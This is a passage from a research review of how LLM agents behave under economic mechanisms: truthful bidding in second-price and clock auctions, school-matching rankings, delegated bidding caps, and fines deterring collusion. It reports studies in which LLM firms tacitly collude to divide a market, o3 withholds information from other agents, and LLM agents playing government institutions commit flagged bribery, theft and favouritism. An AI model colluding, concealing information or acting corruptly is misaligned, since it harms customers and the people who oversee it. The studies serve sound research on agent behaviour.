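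Reasoning does not affect every model in the same way in longer games with other agents. In Borah's games, GPT-5.4 Mini conserved fish without extended reasoning, and groups of Gemini 3.1 Flash agents survived every game with an honest king, who took only 15% of what was left. Among the 2025 reasoning models in Yadav and colleagues' simulated organisation, o3 withheld information from other agents, while Gemini 2.5 Pro shared nearly all of it.

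Even the strongest recent models spend points for no return in some settings. In Chen's experiment on group loyalty, GPT-6 Astra spent a point to display its group's badge, although it needed no reasoning to find the option that kept the point.

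## Do LLM agents tell the truth when truth-telling pays best?

In most of the games so far, the best action depended on something the researchers couldn't see, such as what an agent expected the others to do. In a strategy-proof mechanism, the best action is much easier to identify, because an agent that cares only about its own outcome can never gain from a false report. Researchers have tested LLM agents on two well-known mechanisms of this kind, the second-price auction and deferred acceptance.

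### Why a bidder should bid its value

Suppose a bidder values an item at $30. Since the winner pays the second-highest bid, only the highest of the other bids matters. The table gives the bidder's profit from three possible bids.

| Highest rival bid | Profit from bidding $25 | Profit from bidding $30 | Profit from bidding $35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| $27 | $0 | $3 | $3 |
| $33 | $0 | $0 | −$3 |
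| $40 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Bidding $25 instead of $30 changes the result only if the highest rival bid falls between them, and then the bidder misses a profitable purchase. Bidding $35 instead of $30 changes the result only if the highest rival bid is between $30 and $35, and then the bidder pays more than the item is worth to it. The same reasoning applies to every other bid below or above $30. Bidding $30 is never worse and sometimes better, so it is a dominant strategy. William Vickrey published this argument in 1961.

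Since $30 is at least as good in every row, the bidder doesn't need to know how likely each row is. Any bidder that prefers more money to less should bid $30, whatever its attitude to risk. This makes the auction a cleaner test than the reserve-price experiment, in which a low price could reflect either caution or a mistake. Other motives can still matter. For example, a spiteful bidder has a reason to bid above its value.

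In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so a bidder with a value of $30 would earn nothing by bidding $30 and has to bid less to profit. With three risk-neutral bidders, whose values are equally likely to be anywhere between zero and some maximum, each bids two thirds of its value in equilibrium, so this bidder would bid $20.

### How deferred acceptance works

Deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962, assigns students to schools without using prices. Each school has a priority order over students, and each student submits a ranking of schools. In the version in which students propose, the procedure has four steps:

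1. Each student applies to the first school on their list.
2. Each school provisionally holds its highest-priority applicants, up to its number of places, and rejects the rest.
3. Each rejected student applies to the next school on their list. Schools compare the new applicants with those they are holding, and again keep the ones with the highest priority.
4. Step 3 repeats until no school rejects anyone. The provisional places then become final.

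Three schools, X, Y and Z, have one place each. Ann and Ben both rank them X, Y, Z, while Cal ranks them Y, X, Z. School X gives priority to Ann, then Ben, then Cal, and school Y to Ben, then Cal, then Ann. In the first round, X holds Ann and rejects Ben, and Y holds Cal. Ben then applies to Y, which replaces Cal with him. Cal applies to X, is rejected because X prefers Ann, and ends up at Z. Applying to X first did not hurt Ben's chances at Y, so he had no reason to hide his preference for X. Alvin Roth proved in 1982 that a truthful ranking is a dominant strategy for every student under this procedure.

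The Boston mechanism, once used by Boston's public schools, looks very similar to deferred acceptance but makes every acceptance final at once. Y would take Cal in the first round, and Ben would apply too late and end up at Z. He would have got Y by falsely ranking it first. A student who treats deferred acceptance like the Boston mechanism will therefore lie about their ranking unnecessarily.

### Four models that bid too little

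*Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, September 2026) reports tests of both mechanisms on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B. The researchers chose these models, which date from 2024 and early 2025, because they understood the tasks but still made mistakes.

In the auctions, each of three bidders had a private value between $0 and $49. In the matching task, four students ranked four schools. The prompt gave the student's true ranking, so an honest agent only had to copy it, but it also indicated which schools most applicants seemed to favour. The ranking error is the share of the six pairs of schools that the agent put in the wrong order. The middle column of figures comes from an ascending-clock auction, described below.

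| Model | Average bid minus value, sealed bids | Average bid minus value, ascending clock | Ranking error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.5 | −$0.1 | 5.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.6 | −$1.2 | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o | −$3.3 | −$0.5 | 1.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.3 | −$0.3 | 2.6% |

All four models bid below their values on average. People in second-price experiments tend to bid above theirs, so a researcher who used these agents to forecast an auction's revenue would probably guess too low. Claude's bids missed its value by about $2 on average, but its average deviation was small because overbids and underbids partly cancelled out. The mean ranking error of 4.2% is about one swapped pair in every four lists. GPT-4o was the second-worst bidder but the best at ranking, so a model's score on one mechanism does little to predict its score on the other.

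### A sensible plan for a different auction

Before each bid, the agent wrote a plan with a median length of 68 words. The most common plan was to bid slightly below the item's value to keep a profit margin. GPT-4o, whose value for the item was $34, wrote, "Bid just below my value to maximize my profit if I win." This plan would be reasonable in a first-price auction, but in a second-price auction the other bids already determine the winner's margin.

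Zhu and colleagues also had GPT-4o bid in first-price and third-price auctions. In a third-price auction, the winner pays the third-highest bid, and the equilibrium is to bid above one's value. For a risk-neutral bidder who values the item at $30, the equilibrium bids under first-, second- and third-price rules are about $20, $30 and $60. The payment rule hardly affected GPT-4o's bids, which averaged 82%, 88% and 88% of its value. For a $30 item, those would be about $25, $26 and $26.

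The agents carried out their plans accurately. When a plan included an amount, the correlation between that amount and the actual bid was at least 0.97 in every model, so the mistake was in the planning. The worst bids followed plans that did not relate the bid to the item's value, such as Gemma's frequent plans to be cautious. Those bids averaged $4.84 below value.

Underbidding does not always put the item in the wrong hands. If all three bidders bid $3 below their values, the one with the highest value still wins, and the seller receives $3 less. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), published in August, reports a similar result for two small Llama models under a strategy-proof mechanism. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid equalled its true value of 90 in all 30 runs, while Llama 3.1 8B bid between 75 and 100 and was exactly truthful only once. The outcome was still efficient in every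 run for both models. This can happen only when the errors are too small to change who wins. (A first analysis had made Scout look less truthful because the software read the first number in each reply as the bid, when the bid was the last.)

### Making the right choice obvious

In 2017, Shengwu Li proposed obvious strategy-proofness, a stricter standard than strategy-proofness. A mechanism meets this standard if, at any point where an agent could first deviate from the recommended strategy, the best possible outcome from deviating is no better than the worst possible outcome from following it.

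The sealed-bid auction fails this test. A bidder who bids her true value of $30 may gain nothing, while one who bids $25 could, in the best case, win the item for free and gain $30. Bidding $30 is still right, but to see why, the bidder has to compare how the two bids do against each possible set of rival bids.

An ascending clock auction passes this test. In Zhu and colleagues' version, the price starts at zero and rises in steps of 50 cents, and each bidder decides at every step whether to stay or leave. The last bidder left wins and pays the price at which the second-to-last bidder left. If a bidder values the item at $30 and the price is $20, leaving earns her nothing, while planning to stay until $30 earns her nothing at worst. Once the price passes $30, leaving still earns her nothing and staying can't earn her a profit, so she can decide when to leave without thinking about the other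 bidders.

All four models bid closer to value with the clock, though Gemini only slightly. This is the best evidence of why the models underbid. The agents weren't told when others left, so the clock gave them no extra information, and leaving at a given price has the same consequences as submitting that price as a sealed bid. An agent with a stable preference over outcomes should therefore stop at about the same price in both formats, even if it underbids out of generosity to lower the price a rival pays. Since most of GPT-4o's and Gemma's underbidding disappeared, it probably came from difficulty in finding the best bid. The clock may hide a few mistakes, because the winner never reveals when it would have left.

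The matching task also has a step-by-step version, which is obviously strategy-proof for the school priorities used in the experiment. Students answer questions such as whether Y is their favourite among the remaining schools, and a student who says yes gets the place at once. Gemini and GPT-4o made no mistakes in 179 and 188 decisions, Gemma made 3 in 210, and Claude made 16 in 194. These rates aren't comparable with the ranking errors, which count pairs of schools. Claude mostly erred by rejecting its favourite school. The prompt may have encouraged this with its statement that a rejected school would remain available, when in fact another student could take it before the next question.

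### Which explanations helped?

A designer who can't change the format can still change how the prompt explains it. Zhu and colleagues tested many additions to the prompt while keeping the rules the same. One was a payoff tree, which lists what happens if the agent wins or loses, or if a school accepts or rejects it. Another was a safety statement, which for auctions includes the sentence "Your bid determines IF you win, not WHAT you pay" and for matching begins "Rejections only redirect, never eliminate."

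The table shows the average absolute difference between bid and value, and the ranking error. A dash means the paper reports no result for that combination.

| Addition to the prompt | Bid error | Ranking error |
|---|---|---|
| None | about $3.20 | 4.2% |
| Payoff tree | $1.29 | 1.7% |
| Safety statement | $1.95 | 0.2% |
| Everyone is rational, and everyone knows it | $2.13 | – |
| Consider the worst case for each bid | $3.07 | – |
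| What will the others do? | $3.93 | 5.1% |
| What do the others expect you to do? | $3.87 | 9.1% |
| What will you do if your first choice rejects you? | – | 7.8% |

The safety statement cut ranking errors from about one swapped pair in every four lists to one in every eighty. The improvements in bidding are less certain. The payoff tree and the safety statement each reduced the bid error in all four models, and both reductions were significant in an ordinary test, but they narrowly missed the usual threshold after a correction for the 20 additions tested. Neither was significant in a check that treated each model as a single observation, though that standard is hard to meet with only four models.

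Asking agents to think about their opponents made bids worse, although the second of those two effects on bids was no longer significant after the correction. In both mechanisms, the best choice doesn't depend on what others do, so such questions can only distract an agent or suggest that it should be strategic. Gemma's ranking error rose from 2.6% to 14.3% when the prompt asked what others expected of it. The prompt about shared rationality is an exception, perhaps because it also asked whether there was a strategy that all rational bidders would converge on, which comes close to revealing the answer.

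The safety statement may also have worked as advice that the agents trusted without understanding why it was true. Including the same sentence in an auction where it is false could test this. Zhu and colleagues have tested false safety statements on more capable models but have not reported the results.

The agents' plans were a poor indicator of which prompt improved their bids. Bids improved after the auction safety statement, even though none of the 600 plans written after it repeated its point. The worst-case prompt raised the share of plans that mentioned worst cases from 2% to 43% but barely changed the average bid error.

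### Cautious and reckless bidders

Three further prompts each assigned an attitude to risk, using the example of a coin toss that pays $10 or nothing. The risk-averse persona would pay $4 for it, the risk-neutral one $5 and the risk-seeking one $6. None of these attitudes should affect a bid in a second-price auction or a ranking under deferred acceptance.

Risk-averse agents bid $4.71 below their values on average, compared with $2.67 for agents without a persona, and their ranking error rose from 4.2% to 18.8%. The risk-seeking persona led Claude to bid $8.40 above its value on average but affected the other models less. The risk-neutral persona reduced underbidding to $1.82 but made rankings worse.

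First-price logic can't explain the cautious bids either. A standard result in auction theory is that risk-averse bidders in a first-price auction bid more than risk-neutral ones, because a higher bid raises their chance of winning. The agents seem to have acted out caution by bidding low, whether or not this reduced their risk. In the matching task, they may have moved up schools that seemed easier to get into, which can be sensible under the Boston mechanism.

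Researchers may give agents in a governance simulation different risk attitudes to make the population more realistic. They could then easily conclude that a second-price auction works badly with cautious bidders, when in fact the persona makes the agents bid badly.

### More capable models and one confusing sentence

An appendix to *Engineering Simplicity* repeats the auctions with GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under the standard rules, the models' bids differed from their assigned values by an average of 3 cents, so the payoff tree and the safety statement had no room to improve the bidding. Many of the models' plans contained a formal proof that bidding one's value is a dominant strategy, including 55% of GPT-5's and 43% of Sonnet 5's, compared with almost none of the older models' plans.

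The underbidding result therefore applies to four older models that the researchers selected for their mistakes, and a designer shouldn't expect underbidding from a current model reading ordinary auction rules. The appendix covers only auctions, so it doesn't show whether the ranking errors have disappeared too.

Some of the more capable models were still sensitive to wording. One version of the prompt restated the second-price auction rules by saying that an agent's "price to win" would be the highest bid by anyone else, and that an agent bidding more than this would win and pay "this price". GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini kept bidding their exact values, but Sonnet 5 went from perfect bids to an average error of $8.70, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's error rose from $0.12 to $2.24.

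In 145 plans, most of them written under this wording, Sonnet 5 solved the wrong auction. It correctly derived the equilibrium of a first-price auction and bid two thirds of its value. The average value was $24.50, so this mistake alone would produce an error of about $8. GPT-4o had made a vaguer version of the same mistake with the standard wording. A company that deploys bidding agents should probably test them on the exact text of its own rules, since good results with the textbook wording may not carry over.

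### Newer models in matching markets

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, published in June 2026, provides some of the missing evidence on matching. It tested GPT-5.2, with reasoning switched off, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in markets where five applicants each submitted a ranking of five places. Every agent knew everyone's preferences, which made profitable lies as easy as possible to spot. The researchers varied the preferences and whether they described the market as one for jobs, high schools or nurseries.

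They also tested three mechanisms besides deferred acceptance and the Boston mechanism. In random serial dictatorship, applicants take turns in random order, and each gets the best remaining place on their list. In top trading cycles, applicants in effect swap priorities. Both are strategy-proof. Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance cancels applications that displaced someone else and then failed anyway, but applicants can sometimes gain by lying.

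| Mechanism | Truthful rankings, LLM agents | Truthful rankings, people in earlier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | 95% | about 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted version | 87% | about 70% |
| Random serial dictatorship | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Top trading cycles | mostly 70–90% for Gemini, higher for GPT-5.2 | 56–96% |

The first two rows are the closest comparison with people, because they use the same instructions and the two sets of preferences in which the adjusted version can reward lying. The agents were more truthful than people under both mechanisms. People were more honest under the adjusted version, where honesty is not always best, while the agents showed the opposite pattern. Although agents like these would make good applicants, they would not be a reliable substitute for human applicants.

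Strategy-proofness did not fully predict honesty. Gemini lied more under top trading cycles, where lying never helps, than under the adjusted version, where it sometimes does. Top trading cycles is hard to follow, whereas an applicant in a serial dictatorship can easily see that a false ranking can only hurt. The story also mattered, as GPT-5.2 was less truthful in the job market than in the two school markets, although the rules and preferences were the same.

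The prompts did not name the mechanisms or say whether honesty was a dominant strategy, but some agents mentioned both in their reasoning. They may have recognised deferred acceptance from their training data and remembered the standard advice to report honestly. If so, their honesty under a famous mechanism is weak evidence of how they would behave under a new one. Sonnet 5's error fits this explanation, because an unfamiliar description led it to give the textbook answer for a different auction.

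The agents misreported far more often under the Boston mechanism, and those who did often got a place they preferred to the one they would have had if everyone had been honest. This suggests that many of the lies were well chosen, although the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of an agent's own lie, because other agents were lying too. Under the efficiency-adjusted version, lying often left the agent worse off, even when the preferences made a profitable lie possible.

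Using a mechanism usually worked better than letting the agents negotiate. The researchers counted an outcome as stable if no applicant and institution both preferred each other to their assigned partners. Deferred acceptance produced a stable outcome in at least 86% of runs in every condition, while negotiation between randomly paired agents never did so in more than 60%. Agents who could choose whom to approach did better than randomly paired ones, reaching stable outcomes in 99% or 100% of runs in a few conditions.

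### Lying to one's own agent

When an LLM agent bids for a user, someone has to tell it what the item is worth to that user. Even if the mechanism is strategy-proof for the bidders, the user can still gain by misinforming the agent. Dube (2026) works out when this happens in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* The most a user can gain from a false report is the difference between the result of an honest report and the best result the agent would produce from any report. This follows almost directly from the definitions, but it usefully shifts attention from the auction's rules to the agent's behaviour.

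In one of Dube's examples, the best bid is half of the user's value, but a safety rule caps the agent's bid at 40% of the value the user reports. A user with a value of $200 wants to bid $100, but an honest report allows at most $80. The user can still get the $100 bid by reporting a value of $250, so the rule gives the user a reason to exaggerate without preventing the bid.

Dube tested 25 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek-V4 Pro, as bidding agents in a first-price auction against one rival, whose bid was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 300. A user with value v who bids b earns (v − b) × b/300 on average, which is highest at b = v/2. Seventeen models bid half the reported value every time, up to the rival's maximum of 300. After each model chose its bid, the experiment reduced any amount above 40 to two fifths of its size. The models did not know about this reduction.

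If a user's true value is 200 and they report it honestly, the agent bids 100, which the cap reduces to 40 + 0.4 × 60 = 64. The user then earns 136 × 64/300, or about 29.0. If the user instead claims a value of 380, the agent bids 190, the cap reduces this to 100, and the user earns 33.3. Some exaggeration was profitable with all 25 models, and for most of them the best report averaged 1.76 times the true value.

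No agent lied in this experiment, and most did exactly what they were asked. The incentive to lie came from a cap that Dube imposed, which is not a feature of any real product. The same incentive appeared in a second-price auction, where an honest report would have been best without the cap. With the cap, the best report averaged 1.54 times the true value across five models.

Dube proves that if a limit of this kind moves the honest bid away from the best one, and some other report can still produce the best bid, then honesty is no longer optimal. The alternative is to put the best bid out of reach of every report. With a hard cap of 40, exaggeration no longer helped with any model, because no report could produce a bid above 40, but users lost an average of 16.2 points compared with the best uncapped bid.

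Letting the agent account for the cap before it bids can restore honest reporting, if the agent can do the arithmetic. When the prompt disclosed the cap's formula, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted their bids almost perfectly, but GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Grok 4.3 overcorrected so much that the gain from a false report was larger than before. When the prompt instead offered four permitted bids (a quarter, a half, three quarters or all of the reported value), every model except GPT-4o chose the best one. However, the menu worked partly by removing the restriction, since it included the ideal bid, so a designer who needed the cap to limit spending could not use the menu.

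### Mistakes, motives and different games

The first-price plans, Sonnet 5's two-thirds bids and the failed attempts to adjust for a cap are errors of calculation, by which I mean broadly that the agent misread the problem or could not solve it. For the older models, the strongest evidence of such errors is that their bids improved under the clock format, even though the outcomes at stake stayed the same. The lies under top trading cycles are probably errors of calculation too, as are the unprofitable lies under the efficiency-adjusted version. A designer can reduce such errors with clearer rules, a simpler format or a more capable model.

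The effect of the risk personas looks more like a change of objective than a misunderstanding. No attitude to monetary risk justifies these bids, but an agent trying to act cautious, or to win at any price, might well choose them. An agent that misunderstood what caution requires would also choose them. Giving the same personas to agents in the clock auction would help separate the two explanations, because an agent acting out caution should leave early there too. If it does, explaining the auction more clearly won't help, and the designer has to change the persona.

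Profitable lies under the Boston mechanism and inflated reports to a capped bidding agent are correct responses to rules that reward them. More capable agents will probably find more opportunities to gain by misreporting, so the designer has to change the rules in these cases.

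## When do fines and other sanctions change behaviour?

Many rules are profitable to break. A fisher gains by exceeding a catch limit, and a firm gains by fixing prices. The usual remedy is a sanction, meaning a fine, suspension or other loss imposed for a violation. A designer can calculate how large the sanction must be to deter violations if agents maximise their payoffs. If they don't, a sanction of that size may be too small, unnecessary or harmful.

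### How large must a fine be?

Suppose an agent with wealth w can gain g by breaking a rule. With probability p, the authorities detect the violation and impose a fine S. The agent keeps the gain either way, so its expected wealth after a violation is

(1 − p)(w + g) + p(w + g − S) = w + g − pS.

Complying leaves it with w. A payoff maximiser therefore has no reason to break the rule if

pS ≥ g.

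The deterrence condition requires the probability of detection times the sanction to be at least as large as the gain from the violation. The economist Gary Becker built his 1968 theory of crime on calculations of this kind.

Let wealth be 100, the gain 20, the detection probability 0.25 and the fine 80. The expected fine is 0.25 × 80 = 20, which equals the gain. A violator ends with 120 if undetected and 40 if detected. The table compares three agents that face these numbers but have different utility functions.

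| Utility of wealth | Utility from complying | Expected utility from violating | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth itself (risk-neutral) | 100 | 0.75 × 120 + 0.25 × 40 = 100 | Indifferent |
| Square root of wealth (risk-averse) | 10 | 0.75 × 10.95 + 0.25 × 6.32 = 9.80 | Complies |
| Square of wealth (risk-seeking) | 10,000 | 0.75 × 14,400 + 0.25 × 1,600 = 11,200 | Violates |

A fine of about 69 would deter the risk-averse agent. No fine would deter the risk-seeking one, because violating would still have an expected utility of 10,800 even if the fine took everything the agent had. More frequent inspection would deter it. If the detection probability rises to 0.35 and the fine stays at 80, the expected utility of violating falls to 9,920. A designer who expects risk-seeking agents should therefore spend money on detection instead of raising the fine. Most current models are close to risk-neutral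 in simple even-odds gambles, but this may not hold when the chance of a fine is one in four.

The condition also changes if the agent wants something other than money. Suppose getting away with a violation also brings prestige worth 5 points. The agent gets the prestige 75% of the time, which adds 3.75 to the expected gain. The fine must then rise to 23.75/0.25 = 95 to deter a risk-neutral agent. A designer who considered only the monetary payoffs would set the fine at 80 and see agents break the rule for no apparent reason.

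An agent can act only on the detection probability it believes. If it believes the probability is 0.2 when it is really 0.25, it calculates the expected cost of a fine of 80 as 16 instead of 20, and breaks the rule when the gain is between the two. So when a fine fails to deter agents in a simulation, they may be indifferent to money, risk-seeking, pursuing another goal, or wrong about the probability of detection.

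### Two firms, two products and a regulator

The fullest test of fines on LLM agents is *Institutional AI*, from January 2026. It uses a Cournot duopoly, in which two firms each choose how much to produce and the total supply determines the price. Both firms can make two products. One firm makes the first for $40 a unit and the second for $50, and the other firm's costs are reversed. Each product's price starts at $100 and falls by 50 cents for every unit of it sold. Each firm can make up to 100 units a round and is prompted to maximise long-run profit.

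In the one-round Nash equilibrium, each firm makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, and earns about $1,444. If the firms collude by dividing the market, so that each makes 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other, each earns $1,800, about $356 more per round. Lin and colleagues had earlier found that LLM firms drift into this kind of division without talking to each other or being told to collude.

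The experiment had three regimes. In the first, nobody regulated the firms. In the second, the prompt prohibited collusion, market division and restricting output. In the third, a non-LLM program checked the public sales figures for signs such as heavy specialisation or one firm dominating a product. A firm that triggered the program first got a warning, then fines, and in the worst case a suspension that stopped all its production. The fines took 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, depending on the firm's record, with a minimum of $200. Two clean rounds earned a firm a credit that reduced its penalty.

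At the collusive profit of $1,800, those rates give fines of $630, $1,350 and $1,800. By the deterrence condition, a risk-neutral firm would stop colluding if it expected a fine in at least 56% of rounds at the lowest rate, 26% at the middle rate or 20% at the highest. The fines were therefore large enough to deter a payoff maximiser, provided the program detected collusion reasonably often.

The paper's version of the condition is slightly too lenient because it compares the gain from one round with the chance of a sanction over a whole monitoring window. The two should cover the same period. In runs with any enforcement, the first sanction took effect around the fifth round on average. By then, a firm that had colluded from the start would have gained about $1,780, and a single fine at the lowest rate would recover only about a third of that.

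### Less collusion under fines

GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash each played against a copy of itself and against each of the other two models. The researchers ran each of these six pairings 15 times under each regime, giving 90 runs per regime. They graded collusion by how far specialisation and market concentration exceeded their Nash equilibrium levels. For example, a run counted as severe collusion if either firm devoted more than about 84% of its output to one product, compared with 64% in equilibrium.

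| Share of runs (%) | Mild | Moderate | Strong | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 11.1 | 17.8 | 21.1 | 50.0 |
| Written prohibition | 11.1 | 20.0 | 24.4 | 44.4 |
| Monitoring, notices and fines | 47.8 | 27.8 | 18.9 | 5.6 |

The average grade fell in all six configurations under the third regime. The prohibition had little effect overall, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. The researchers conclude that enforceable consequences bind agents optimising for profit, but a written prohibition doesn't.

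These grades describe who made what, not what customers paid. Two firms can divide a market and still flood it, and Lin and colleagues' agents often produced more than a monopolist would. The profit figures don't settle the matter either. Total profit fell by 16% between the first and third regimes, but fines may account for some of the drop. (The paper's "profit excess" seems to divide the profit from a whole run by the equilibrium profit from a single round, so it can't serve as a measure of overcharging.)

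### Was it the fines or the notices?

The results fit payoff maximisation. Ignoring a prohibition that has no consequences doesn't reduce a firm's profit, and agents mostly ignored it. When fines made collusion unprofitable, most agents colluded less. But the third regime, which introduced the fines, also changed what the agents read, so the fines may not be the only cause of the drop.

Every round, each firm received a notice with its regulatory status, its rival's status and the conditions for regaining good standing. A fined firm also saw its penalty rate and how much it had paid. Notices to firms under review or penalty included the instruction "Diversify across commodities", which is almost the definition of a low collusion grade. An agent indifferent to money would have scored well by following the latest instruction in its prompt. The written prohibition also listed market division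 as an offence and included a warning that the firm's decisions might be monitored. But it stayed the same every round, specified no penalty and gave the firm no feedback on its own conduct. It also included an instruction to set the quantities that maximised the firm's profit.

The regulator still issued 427 fines, nearly five per run, along with 303 warnings and 12 suspensions. Only nine of the 90 runs had no enforcement. The notices did not give the thresholds that triggered a sanction, so even a perfect maximiser might have had to pay a few fines to find the limits. The fines alone therefore do not show that the agents failed to maximise their payoffs.

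The form of the fine may also have weakened its effect. The program based fines on past rounds, so a firm could not escape a fine by changing its output in the current round. A fine of 35% of profit does not change which output is most profitable, because it reduces every profit by the same proportion. At 100%, the firm keeps nothing, whatever it produces. The only reason to diversify is to end the penalties sooner, and an agent that plans just one round ahead would not account for that. Some of the 427 fines may therefore have gone to agents that pursued profit but planned badly.

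*Institutional AI* reports no condition in which firms received the notices without the fines. The researchers varied how prominent the fines were while tuning the system, but report no results from those trials. Two more conditions would separate the effect of the notices from that of the fines. In one, firms would get the status updates and the advice to diversify, with no mention of money and no deductions. In the other, the regulator would deduct fines without telling the firms, so that the fines appeared only as lower profits in their records. If the notices alone cut severe collusion to about 6%, the fines were not needed for that reduction. If the unannounced fines had the same effect, the agents must have been responding to their payoffs.

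Changing the size of the fine would test payoff maximisation even more directly. A maximiser that knows the odds should change its behaviour only when the fine's expected cost exceeds the gain. An agent that reacts to the word "penalty" would respond about equally to a fine of $50 and one of $1,800.

### Penalties that exist only in the prompt

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to the notice-only condition, but in one-round games. It has 1,535 scenarios about risks from AI, each structured as a simple two-player game. In one of them, a prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister and a rival state each decide whether to limit autonomous weapons. Two copies of a model play the two sides. Without any mechanism, 15 models reached the outcome with the highest total payoff 61% of the time.

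The researchers then gave six of the models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5 Mini, one of five additions to the prompt. Each addition described a mechanism, but the game's scoring did not change.

| Mechanism | What the prompt adds |
|---|---|
| Message | The other side has promised to take the cooperative action |
| Contract | A binding agreement commits the other side to that action |
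| Penalty | Both sides face "substantial monetary penalties" if they fail to take it |
| Payment | The other side will pay you enough to make it your most profitable option |
| Mediator | A respected mediator recommends that you take it |

All five mechanisms raised the share of socially best outcomes above the 62% that these models reached without them. The mediator raised it most, by 31 percentage points, and the contract least, by 3. Payoff maximisation makes the mediator's effect hard to explain, because its advice adds no reward or penalty. But the advice names the action that the researchers count as correct, so the gain mainly shows that the models take advice. The penalty and payment prompts also name that action, so their effects could come from the recommendation too. The penalty has no stated amount, so nobody can calculate whether it should have been large enough to change a payoff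 maximiser's choice.

Contracts and messages backfired in Chicken, a game named after drivers who race towards each other. Each player does best by going straight while the other swerves, and both do worst if neither swerves. Crashes rose from 6% of games to 38% with contracts and 26% with messages. Each player had been told that the other would swerve, so going straight offered the highest payoff, and they crashed when both did so. A payoff maximiser would have made the same choice, so this failure is better evidence of maximising than any of the successes.

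The researchers also count how often agents reach a Nash equilibrium. This rate falls slightly under penalties and payments, which they interpret as agents departing from equilibrium to cooperate. But they use the equilibria of the original game, without the penalties and payments. A penalty large enough to matter would make cooperation an equilibrium, so agents who cooperated would not be departing from equilibrium.

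Even without a mechanism, the way the prompt presented payoffs made a large difference to cooperation. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 both cooperated in 98% of the prisoner's dilemmas when the prompt gave only the story, but never when it gave only the table of payoffs. Agents may also respond quite differently to a sanction when it is part of a serious situation than when it is a number in a table, so a fine that works in one presentation needs testing in the other.

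### Sanctions that players arrange themselves

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) compares mechanisms that change the payoffs or the order of play. Six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, played four social dilemmas in every possible pairing or group. Each agent was instructed to maximise its own points. Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected nearly every time.

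In this prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. The four mechanisms punish defection in different ways.

- Under a contract, players agree on payments that depend on their actions. If a lone defector owes its partner 2 points, it ends with 1 instead of 3, and the partner ends with 2 instead of 0. Cooperation becomes the dominant strategy. In terms of the deterrence condition, the gain from defecting is 1, the sanction is 2 and detection is certain.
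- Under mediation, a player can hand its decision to a mediator whose plan is public, such as "cooperate if both players delegate, otherwise defect". A player who stays out and defects gets 1 instead of 2.
- Under repetition, the same players meet again with probability 0.8 after each round. Defecting gains 1 point now, but if the partner then defects for good, it costs 1 point in every later round, or 4 points on average.
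- Under reputation, partners change every round but can see a player's record, so any punishment has to come from strangers.

For contracts and mediation, the agents also wrote the proposals and voted on which one to use. The table gives average payoffs over the four games, scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. Tewolde and colleagues tested two forms of reputation, which differ in how much of the past a player can see. They also calculated what would happen if users kept switching to whichever models earned the most, but their measure doesn't work for reputation.

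| Mechanism | Average payoff | After users switch to better-earning models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including partners' past partners | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, contracts, mediators, repetition and reputation can all sustain full cooperation among selfish players. In practice, the mechanisms with more certain punishment produced more cooperation. Contracts and mediators punish defection automatically and immediately, while repetition relies on one partner to retaliate and reputation relies on agents who have not yet met the offender. Agents in the reputation games also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record, so a good reputation brought little benefit and agents had little to lose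 by defecting.

These results match the predictions of mechanism design more closely than any other evidence on sanctions. The agents defected when that earned them more points, and most cooperated when a mechanism made cooperation more rewarding. Most of their written reasoning also referred to their own points. But the prompt told them to care only about those points, so the results show only that recent models can pursue that goal competently. An agent with a persona or a vaguer goal might respond differently. GPT-4o was less competent than the other models. It earned the least under both contracts and mediation, and sometimes identified the best action but then chose at random to remain unpredictable.

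An agent may also be able to avoid sanctions altogether, a choice real regulators rarely offer. Here, agents had to vote for a contract before it applied to them. In the public goods game of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, reasoning models often chose the group without sanctions.

### Corruption in simulated governments

Someone has to apply a sanction, and in a simulated government that may be another LLM agent. In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, S P and Kumaraguru (2026) had agents play institutions such as a treasury, a parliament and a central bank under three templates. The "communist" template concentrates executive power and plans the economy centrally. The "socialist" one has an elected parliament, a constitutional court and a mixed economy. The "federal" one has an American-style separation of powers and the most oversight bodies. The templates are stylised, and the researchers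 warn against reading them as evidence about real countries.

Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, read the transcripts in segments and flagged abuses. The table shows the share of runs with at least one flagged case of "core" corruption, such as bribery, theft or favouritism. Each figure comes from 8 to 12 runs.

| Runs with core corruption (%) | Communist | Socialist | Federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 75.0 | 30.0 | 41.7 |
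| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 70.0 | 50.0 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 90.0 | 80.0 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100.0 | 80.0 | 100.0 |

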